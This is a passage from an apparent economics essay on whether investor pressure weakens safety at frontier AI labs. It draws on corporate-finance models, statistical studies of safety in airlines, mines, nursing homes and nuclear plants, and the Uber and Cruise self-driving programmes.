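Shavell's remedies include safety regulation, criminal penalties and making other parties liable, such as a company's shareholders. Shareholder liability works best when the shareholders have assets and can control what the company does. Amazon and Google have the assets but no voting rights at Anthropic. Lawmakers could also require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements can keep out firms that have few assets but whose activities would be worthwhile.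 In AI, keeping out small labs might also reduce the number of competitors, a reduction Dziuda recommends for a different reason.

### Sacrificing what investors cannot see

Managers can also neglect the company's own future. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models a manager who can raise this year's profits by skimping on something that would pay off later, such as looking after customers. Investors see the profits but not the skimping, and they use current profits to forecast future ones, so skimping can raise the share price. The manager gains from a higher price today if he is about to sell shares, fears a takeover or must raise money by issuing stock.

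The investors in this model know that managers inflate profits, so they mark the reported figures down. But if one manager stopped inflating, investors would still mark his figures down, and his company would look worse than it was. Stein likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

Managers in the model reject unseen investments that return less than a hurdle rate h, given by

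1 + h = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r).

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the share of their stock that managers expect to sell at today's price, and α measures how strongly investors' forecasts respond to current profits, on a scale from 0 to 1. If managers care nothing about today's price, π is 0 and the hurdle equals r, as shareholders would want. If r and π are both 10%, the hurdle is 34% when α is 0.1 and 83% when α is 0.5. A small concern for the current share price can therefore lead managers to reject very profitable investments.

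Safety testing resembles the investments that managers cut in this model. An outsider can count a lab's data centres far more easily than judge how thoroughly it tested an AI model. Published test results make that judgement easier, but the lab usually chooses what to test and report.

Michael Jensen, co-author of the 1976 paper, took the opposite view of short-termism. According to Stein, he thought investor pressure stopped managers from wasting money, and that managers became short-sighted when they held too little stock. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains why even impatient shareholders can favour long-term investment. If the share price rises as soon as a company starts a worthwhile project, a trader can sell at a profit years before the project pays off. For this to happen, investors must know about the project and value it correctly. The paper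 also warns that share prices may react to trades that have nothing to do with a company's prospects, which could make it more expensive for companies to raise money.

Young companies partly escape the problem, because their current profits reveal little about their future ones. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about a company's current earnings until those earnings turn positive. A lab that loses money may therefore feel little pressure to report a profit. Stein's model deals only with profits, but the same reasoning implies that a lab will give up some testing to launch sooner if its investors judge it by its launches and cannot see how thoroughly it tests.

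The pressure should be greatest at labs that must keep raising money from investors. Stein argued that a company with ample cash can ignore the market more easily because it doesn't need to sell new shares. Google has more of this freedom than OpenAI, and Anthropic gained some by raising so much at once.

### Owners with stakes in several labs

When one company causes harm, a diversified investor may lose money on its other holdings. If a lab's model disabled banks or power grids, a fund that owned shares in the lab would also lose money on its shares in banks, utilities and their customers. The fund would therefore have a reason to want precautions that the lab's less diversified owners would skip.

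Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google owns part of a lab that competes with its own.

| Investor | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converted all its notes | About 5% |
| Google | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus part of the November 2026 share placement | About 27%, possibly less after later share issues |
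| Nvidia | $10 billion committed in 2025 and $10 billion in the placement | $30 billion, about 3.5% at the February 2026 valuation |

Lichtenberg took the Anthropic percentages from the final prospectus. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report for Amazon's share of OpenAI, and *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives Microsoft's share. Fortune (2026) lists the 2025 commitments and reports that a contract caps Google's stake in Anthropic at 15%. According to Technopolis News, Google and Nvidia took $20 billion of the $26 billion November placement, so Microsoft's part was at most $6 billion.

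Index funds, which buy every company on a list, own shares in the public companies behind several labs, including Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. They can now buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which owns xAI. Index funds own OpenAI only indirectly, through investors such as Microsoft. Axios noted that SpaceX's listing would be an early test of new rules for adding companies to indexes. Large US fund managers don't have to report their end-of-year holdings until February 2027, so the size of their stakes in Anthropic is not yet clear.

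In Gan's model, an investor with equal stakes in every lab would want a common rule that slowed them all. Real stakes are far from equal. Google receives about 13 cents of each dollar of value that Anthropic gains, but all of each dollar that its own AI business gains. Its stake therefore reduces its gain from beating Anthropic by about 13%. Anthropic has no comparable stake in Google, so its gain from beating Google is unchanged. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets such investments as hedges in case a technology company's own AI work falls behind. A company with such a hedge cares less about which lab wins, but it still wants AI to make money.

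Amazon and Google would also lose resale fees if a delay reduced Anthropic's sales. Cloud marketplaces such as theirs brought in about 44% of the lab's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Nvidia sells chips to competing labs and would probably lose more from a slower build-out than it could gain from less rivalry between them.

In the invented launch example, with equity of 1,000, launching now gains the lab's owners 7 on balance, of which Amazon's 14.6% share is about 1. Testing lowers the chance of the accident by 0.8 percentage points, so Amazon would want the lab to wait if the accident would cost Amazon's other businesses more than about 128, before counting any lost fees. An accident that did 10,000 of harm to the world might well cost Amazon that much, but a much smaller one would not. Overlapping ownership therefore gives investors a stronger reason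 to prevent economy-wide disasters than ordinary ones.

Diversification can also make investors more tolerant of risk. A fund with shares in hundreds of companies can absorb the failure of one lab more easily than a founder whose wealth is all in that lab. No portfolio's losses reflect all the harm from an accident, since the victims may own no shares and a death may barely affect any company's profits.

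Owners who wanted a slower race would have to slow several competitors together, which competition authorities might treat as collusion. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, already sees deep conflicts of interest in those investments.

### Whether only profit-maximising labs survive

Investors could also shape the race by choosing which labs to fund, even without changing any lab's decisions. If one lab holds back a profitable model for reasons beyond its legal risks, investors can earn more by backing a rival, which can then buy more chips and hire more researchers. After a few funding rounds, only labs that act like profit-maximisers remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended.

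The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 fits this argument. A lab whose main assets are its people and rented chips can lose both quickly. When the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman, hundreds of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him.

Founder control is a harder case for the argument, because labs can evidently raise enormous sums without giving investors formal control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company run by its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with no financial interest in the lab, can appoint a majority of the directors. Investors still paid about $93.5 billion for shares on these terms. OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned only about 26% of the company by Pritchard's account, but it alone appoints the board.

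But founders who can outvote investors cannot make them buy more shares. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Together, these commitments average more than $27 billion a year while both contracts run. A founder who wanted to give up revenue for safety would still have to pay these bills. Founders may also choose to race for their own reasons, such as a belief that their lab is safer than the others.

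Investors who care about a lab's mission could in principle pay for restraint. Donors funded OpenAI at first, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who finances AI safety research, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Anthropic's stock-market offering raised about 750 times as much. Such investors can help start a lab, but so far they have not supplied enough money to keep one at the frontier.

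Much larger charitable fortunes now exist. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025, a year in which it made about $41 million in grants (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Like the Anthropic founders' pledges, this fortune is mostly shares in the lab itself, so the foundation also has a charitable reason to want a high share price.

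The selection argument is weakest when money is plentiful. For a lab worth $1.5 trillion, the $15 billion cost of waiting in the launch example would be 1% of its value. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, so investors might not notice a loss of that size. A lab can keep its funding without maximising profit, as long as it remains attractive enough to investors. It would find it much harder to survive repeated delays that let a rival take the lead, especially if investors expected one winner.

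Before Anthropic's listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reported that the AI industry hoped the offering would show whether safety measures make a company more or less valuable. The effect of safety measures cannot be determined from the share price alone, because the price also reflects Anthropic's products and growth. Anthropic may have raised money successfully because customers pay for safety, or because it has not yet given up enough profit for investors to mind.

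## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety in older industries

Frontier labs are too few and too young for a statistical study of how investors affect their safety. But economists have compared the long accident records of airlines, factories, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants with the finances of their owners. Most of these studies use regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured differences constant. Researchers could not assign debts or owners to companies at random, so the reliability of each study depends on how well it rules out other explanations.

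### Companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. Rose followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and taxes. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

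Bad managers could cause both losses and accidents, so Rose also compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link grew stronger, which makes lasting differences in management an unlikely explanation. It was clearest among small airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents among large ones. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or inspectors may leave them less room to cut safety spending. The study's main weakness is that an airline in the sample had a fatal accident only about once every six years, too seldom for a precise estimate, so most of the results combine fatal and non-fatal accidents.

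In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) looked for the same pattern across US industry. They matched government injury records from 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing. Cohn and Wardlaw still warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

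They therefore turned to three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 a temporary US tax cut let companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- The financial crisis made it hard to replace loans that happened to fall due in 2008.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could give to their other businesses.

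Injuries generally fell where cash increased and rose where it shrank. A typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by roughly 8 to 12%. The oil test covered only 19 companies. Hidden differences between companies could distort any one of the tests, but they are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three.

Investors in these companies seemed to value safety. Companies whose injury rate was one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less, although Cohn and Wardlaw cannot rule out other reasons for the difference. Companies short of money evidently let injuries rise anyway. Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

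When a company breaks a loan covenant, its lenders gain power over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces become more dangerous after this happens, because lenders press the company to cut costs. Financial discipline can therefore reduce safety when the people at risk are not the lenders.

More money does not always improve safety, however. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. Stopping work for a precaution costs more when the ore is worth more. Events that gave mines extra cash without making their output more valuable reduced injuries. A price boom gives a mine both more cash and more reason to hurry, and in this industry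 the incentive to hurry generally had the larger effect.

### Companies close to a financial target

Stein's model from the 1980s predicts that managers will sacrifice things investors cannot see to report better profits. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested a version of this idea. Stock-market analysts forecast each company's earnings per share, and falling just short of a forecast can sharply lower a company's share price. eBay's share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent, according to Caskey and Ozel's own summary of their paper, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

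Caskey and Ozel studied more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, compared with 3.69 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the gap at roughly 12%. Among the companies that met or narrowly beat the forecast, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the company had cut discretionary spending, such as training and supervision.

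One weakness is that the comparison group includes companies that narrowly missed their forecasts and were probably under just as much pressure as those that met them. The result is therefore better evidence about companies that did what was necessary to reach their targets than about all companies under pressure. Caskey and Ozel also did not observe safety budgets directly, since companies rarely publish them.

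Later researchers found similar patterns with other measures. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study by Qian and colleagues in which injuries were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In a 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, US companies that met or narrowly beat their forecasts released 15% more toxic material. The pollution result is more relevant to AI than the injury results, because pollution harms neighbours who have no contract with the company. State ownership does not remove the problem, as Liu and colleagues found that Chinese state-owned companies emitted more toxic gas when under pressure to deliver earnings.

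Targets may matter for airlines too. The BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports on Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, so airlines were safest when they were far above or far below their goals. This is in tension with Rose's finding that poor years are dangerous. Rose modelled accidents as rising or falling steadily with profit, so she could not have detected a peak at middling profits.

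### Companies that change owners

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that annual injuries fell by 11 to 15% of their earlier level over the four years after such a purchase, although the evidence on debt might suggest a rise. They tracked 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industries.

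Surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, which suggests that companies weren't simply reporting fewer injuries. The new owners stood to gain from better safety, since companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market through an IPO, usually the most profitable way to sell. Companies with more debt still improved less, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result, so something else about the new ownership evidently outweighed the effect of the debt.

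Injuries may have fallen after buyouts because the companies no longer faced pressure from the stock market. The fall was largest at companies that many analysts had followed and whose big investors had traded often. An earlier version of the study, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. The later version calls any conclusion about short-termism speculative, because listed and private companies differ in many ways. Executives told the researchers that closer monitoring and a narrower focus on the main business had helped reduce injuries, though they had an interest in describing their own management favourably. The study's main weakness is that private equity firms may choose to buy companies that were about to improve anyway.

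Gilje and Wittry found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021) that safety in US coal mines deteriorated under publicly listed owners. *The Hidden Cost of Going Public* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes an analysis of 3.7 million employees' reviews of their employers on Glassdoor. Satisfaction fell significantly after an IPO, but this is only indirect evidence about safety.

The results for nursing homes are much worse. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay patients in US nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the data. A simple before-and-after comparison shows that deaths rose by about 2%, but this understates the effect because the homes began to admit healthier patients after the purchase.

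To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. Whether a private equity firm owns a nearby home has little to do with how ill a particular patient is, so choosing by distance places patients in private equity homes somewhat at random. They estimated that private equity ownership raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the 90 days afterwards by 11%. Time with nursing assistants fell by 3% per patient, while the homes' interest payments more than tripled. The method cannot fully correct for the way private equity firms choose homes, and the effect varied widely, with some patients slightly better off.

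Research on other kinds of care does not show uniform harm. Patients in hospitals that private equity firms bought had 25.4% more falls, infections and similar events, according to *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*. But *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* describes the evidence on quality as mixed, with some studies finding lower mortality. For doctors' practices, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) reports no meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits.

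State and charitable ownership do not reliably do better than private ownership either. In Australian care homes, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* found more hospital admissions in both for-profit and non-profit homes than in government homes. But in some regions, death rates were higher in government and for-profit homes than in non-profit ones.

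The case most favourable to market discipline comes from nuclear power. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Regulated utilities could pass their costs on to customers, while the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, even though they produced more electricity. In her summary of the work, Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction). Each estimate is imprecise because such events are rare.

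Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the improvement in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The more cautious conclusion is that competition did not visibly make US reactors more dangerous. Researchers still dispute whether it made them safer.

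### Why financial pressure helps in some industries and harms in others

These studies have different results in large part because the companies they cover differ in four ways: whether an accident is expensive for the owner, whether customers can judge quality, whether anyone else monitors the company, and whether the company is short of cash.

| Setting | Cost of poor safety to the owner | Who notices | Money | Change in safety |
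|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors sold to competing companies | High, because a shutdown stops profitable production | A regulator that can close the plant | Large operating profits | Better, or no clear change |
| Listed companies bought by private equity | Fines and a harder resale | Inspectors and future buyers | More debt, but no quarterly forecasts to meet | Better |
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Low, because few patients go elsewhere | Government raters, whom few patients heed | More debt | Worse on average |
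| Small airlines after bad years | High if they crash | Regulators, insurers and passengers | Short | Worse |
| Metal mines when prices rise | Less than the output that precautions would cost | Safety inspectors | Plentiful | Worse |

These studies were not designed to be compared, and the industries differ in other ways, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence. Caskey and Ozel found a smaller rise in injuries at companies that depended on government contracts, which firms with poor safety records can lose. In states where compensation for injured workers costs employers more, injuries at companies that narrowly met their forecasts were 4.8% lower than at similar companies elsewhere. Both findings suggest that managers under pressure cut safety less when they expect injuries to cost the company money.

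Customers' ability to judge quality matters for the same reason. Nursing-home patients are often frail or confused, and their families respond little to published quality ratings. The government also provides about 75% of an average home's revenue, so the patients who suffer from poor care rarely pay for it themselves. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied most heavily on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where homes competed for patients and reduced it where they had few rivals, so choice may help somewhat.

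Outsiders who watch a company can make up for what customers miss. Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, workplaces in heavily unionised industries had over 6% fewer injuries than others. In nuclear power, *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. A long review might reflect local politics as much as thoroughness, but the pattern held after many statistical controls. In Hausman's explanation, too, an unsafe reactor costs its owner money largely because a regulator can order it to shut down, and she warns that her result might not hold under weaker rules.

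A shortage of cash can lead a firm to neglect safety even when the other conditions favor it. An airline has strong reasons to avoid a crash, but if it cannot pay for maintenance this year, it may risk flying with old parts. Hausman makes a related point about reactors that are about to close. Their owners may skip repairs that the owner of a healthy plant would make, because they have few future profits to protect.

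### Which conditions hold for frontier labs

Unlike struggling airlines, the best-funded labs have plenty of cash. The evidence about debt and cash suggests that the large sums Anthropic and OpenAI raised in 2026 should make both companies safer, since neither has to choose between testing a model and paying its staff.

But the labs look much like mines during a price boom. Their models sell well, computing power is scarce, and investors expect still larger profits from the next model. Engineers who spend a week on testing could have spent it building or selling something very valuable. A funding round gives a lab money for precautions, but the optimism behind the round also makes delay more expensive. Charles and colleagues found that the second effect was usually stronger in mining. AI labs may differ because far more of their value depends on reputation, but there is no obvious reason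 to expect the opposite result.

The boom could also end, and Anthropic would still have to pay Google and Amazon for the computing power it has promised to buy. A lab that could no longer raise money would face the cash shortage described by Rose and by Cohn and Wardlaw. A lab that expected to close or lose the race would have little future left to protect, like the owner of a reactor near the end of its life in Hausman's study.

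AI labs also face financial targets. Analysts now forecast Anthropic's quarterly results, and some of Google's promised investment depends on revenue targets. The research on forecasts suggests that the risk is greatest when a lab is just short of such a target and could meet it with a quick release. This prediction still needs testing, since the workers Caskey and Ozel studied mostly faced ordinary physical hazards.

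Labs' customers can judge some kinds of safety well. A bank that uses a model every day will notice if the model leaks data or deletes files, and it can switch to a competitor more easily than a patient can move out of a nursing home. But it has no practical way to find out whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, and no commercial reason to ask. The buyer knows as little about such dangers as a patient knows about a nursing home's safety and, unlike the patient, may not be the one harmed.

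Outside supervision of AI labs is much weaker than that of aviation or nuclear power. A US reactor needs a licence to operate, while a US lab needs none to release a model, and the White House accord carries no penalties. Without a regulator who can order a shutdown, an unsafe model does not automatically cost its owner money the way an unsafe reactor does. The nuclear result therefore supports combining profit-seeking owners with strict regulation, but offers little support for relying on the owners alone.

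### Why small accidents are weak evidence about catastrophes

Nearly all of these studies measure harms that happen often, because regression needs many cases. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the most common workplace injuries are sprains, bruises and cuts. Rose thought that fatal and non-fatal plane accidents probably have the same underlying causes, which is plausible when both begin with a tired pilot or a worn part. Hausman had to assume that small malfunctions at reactors rise and fall with the risk of a meltdown, because nobody can measure that risk directly.

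Rates of minor injuries and malfunctions don't always track the risk of a disaster. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. A valve like that injures nobody until it fails, so a refinery could reduce its falls and sprains for years while the chance of an explosion grew. Measures of small failures can also improve for bad reasons. An operator that loses money during every shutdown has a motive to prevent malfunctions, but also to keep running when it would be safer to stop.

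Owners also have different incentives to prevent frequent injuries and catastrophes. A company pays for frequent injuries through compensation, lost work and higher wages, so its owners gain from preventing them. Limited liability caps owners' losses from a catastrophe, as Hausman notes about nuclear accidents.

Better data on AI is unlikely to settle whether financial pressure affects safety at the labs. Suppose that six labs operate for ten years and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is about 55%. If pressure from investors doubled the yearly risk to 2%, the chance would still be about 30%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower risk by less than two to one, and would provide almost no evidence about whether investors had changed it. Even with roughly 120 fatal accidents in her sample, Rose could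 not estimate their link to profit very precisely.

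## Two self-driving programmes under investor pressure: Uber and Cruise

A close investigation of a single accident can reveal who made the decisions behind it and why, even where accidents are too rare for statistics. Such investigations exist for two failed self-driving car programmes. The ride-hailing company Uber ran one through its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), and the carmaker General Motors (GM) ran the other through its subsidiary Cruise. Like AI labs, both spent huge sums on software years before it could pay for itself, and both were chasing Waymo, which grew out of Google and had richer backers.

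### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that ATG had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

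The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away, far enough to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between none and along the next lane |
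| 2.6 | Bicycle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. ATG had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw pedestrians cross this way.

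The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and it then held off braking for one second. ATG had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded during that second to alert her. After the delay, the car could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what it could manage on that road, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

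The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes. ATG switched them off during automated driving because the Volvo's radar might interfere with ATG's. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, later re-created the crash using a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. After the crash, ATG removed the interference by changing its radars' frequency.

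That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing also contributed.

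Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. ATG then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. It told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. ATG had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

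### Deadlines, demonstrations and Uber's investors

The NTSB attributed these decisions to technical difficulties and a weak safety culture, and did not consider Uber's finances. Evidence about pressure comes from journalists who obtained internal documents and interviewed employees.

ATG's targets rewarded distance and speed. In the autumn of 2016 its leader, Anthony Levandowski, told engineers to prepare cars to run in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. The fleet had driven a million test miles by September 2017 and two million by December, according to New York Times reporting cited by CityLab (2018). Cutting the crew of each car from two to one let ATG cover twice as many miles with the same number of operators, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver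 from its self-driving cars*.

In March 2018, ATG's cars still drove poorly and were missing its target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo's cars had averaged almost 5,600 miles the year before, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The companies tested in different places, but that can hardly explain a more than 400-fold difference.

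For a November 2018 investigation, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees. They said managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the self-driving unit, and hoped to change his mind with a demonstration ride around April 2018. A public demonstration was to follow at the end of the year. A November 2017 planning document for that event allowed one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were stopping the car from braking or swerving hard on its own.

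The engineers said they had restricted the brakes for safety, since a sudden stop can cause a crash. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions would also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests the engineers may have been trying to please Khosrowshahi, but nobody has produced a message in which an engineer says so. Some employees thought managers wanted to make the car look further along than it was, while others blamed teams that didn't know what other teams had switched off.

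The evidence about incentives is firmer. Uber conceded in its safety report that its earlier measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers count the miles a car drives without help, operators may hesitate to take the wheel when they should. Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people received them and that it had since abolished them.

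All of this pressure came from Khosrowshahi, who controlled ATG's budget. He answered to Uber's shareholders and was preparing the company for an IPO, so the pressure may ultimately have come from them, but this is an inference. The situation resembles Stein's model, in which managers neglect what investors cannot see. A passenger on a demonstration ride notices every jolt but cannot tell that the emergency braking has been restricted. The hurry also predated Khosrowshahi. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that his predecessor, Travis Kalanick, had called self-driving cars "existential" for Uber, because a rival with driverless taxis could undercut a company that pays drivers.

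Investors reportedly wanted Uber to spend less. Five months after the fatal crash, some advised it to sell its self-driving unit, according to Reuters' *Uber advised to sell off its self-driving unit* (2018), which cites The Information. They reportedly objected to the unit's losses of $125 million to $200 million a quarter rather than to the death.

Other investors were still willing to fund ATG thirteen months after the crash. In April 2019, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Their stated aim was to speed up the development and commercialisation of automated ride-sharing (Toyota, 2019). Uber had filed its prospectus a week earlier and expected to list the following month (Los Angeles Times, *Uber’s self-driving unit secures $1-billion investment ahead of IPO*, 2019). The deal gave Uber money for a costly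 project, and a flattering valuation of that project, just before its planned listing.

By then ATG had become more careful. It had kept its cars off public roads for nine months, then resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It had put a second operator back in each car, reactivated Volvo's automatic emergency braking and created a safety department under experienced managers. These changes followed reviews that ATG carried out or commissioned after the crash, months before the new investors arrived. An Arizona prosecutor had also decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The investors may have concluded that ATG had fixed its problems, or only that the death would cost Uber little.

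SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and other investors spent months in 2020 privately urging Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to reconsider the self-driving programme because of its cost and long timetable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). The self-driving unit, ATG, was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. In December 2020 Uber agreed to give ATG and $400 million in cash to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in return for 26% of Aurora. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put ATG's implied value at about $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019. Investors could evidently press Uber to change course, but these reports show them doing so only after the 2018 crash, and for financial reasons.

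### Cruise and the payment for driverless cars

GM bought Cruise in 2016. Two years later, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. It would pay $900 million immediately and the other $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment" (GM, 2018). Cruise could earn the second payment only by getting its cars ready to launch, whereas Google's $30 billion for Anthropic depends on revenue, which a lab can increase in several ways.

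The contract also required patience from GM and SoftBank, neither of which could try to cash out for seven years, according to Fortune (2018). Fortune also reported that SoftBank cited both Cruise's speed and its approach to safety as reasons for investing.

GM expected to offer rides on a large scale from 2019. In July of that year, Cruise postponed the launch to do more testing, even though this also delayed the $1.35 billion that was conditional on launching. Making funding conditional on a launch therefore doesn't always produce one. Cruise could wait partly because GM and other investors, including Walmart in 2021, supplied more money in the meantime. A company with no other source of cash would have found the delay much harder.

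Cruise opened its driverless service in San Francisco to the public early in 2022. Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and interim chief executive, announced that it had "officially hit that milestone", according to Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles*. SoftBank was then due to invest another $1.35 billion, but it never did. IoT World Today's *GM Ups Stake in Cruise* reports that GM bought SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion and supplied the $1.35 billion itself. SoftBank more than doubled its money in less than four years and left eighteen months before Cruise's worst accident, so the seven-year term did not keep it invested long enough to bear any of the losses.

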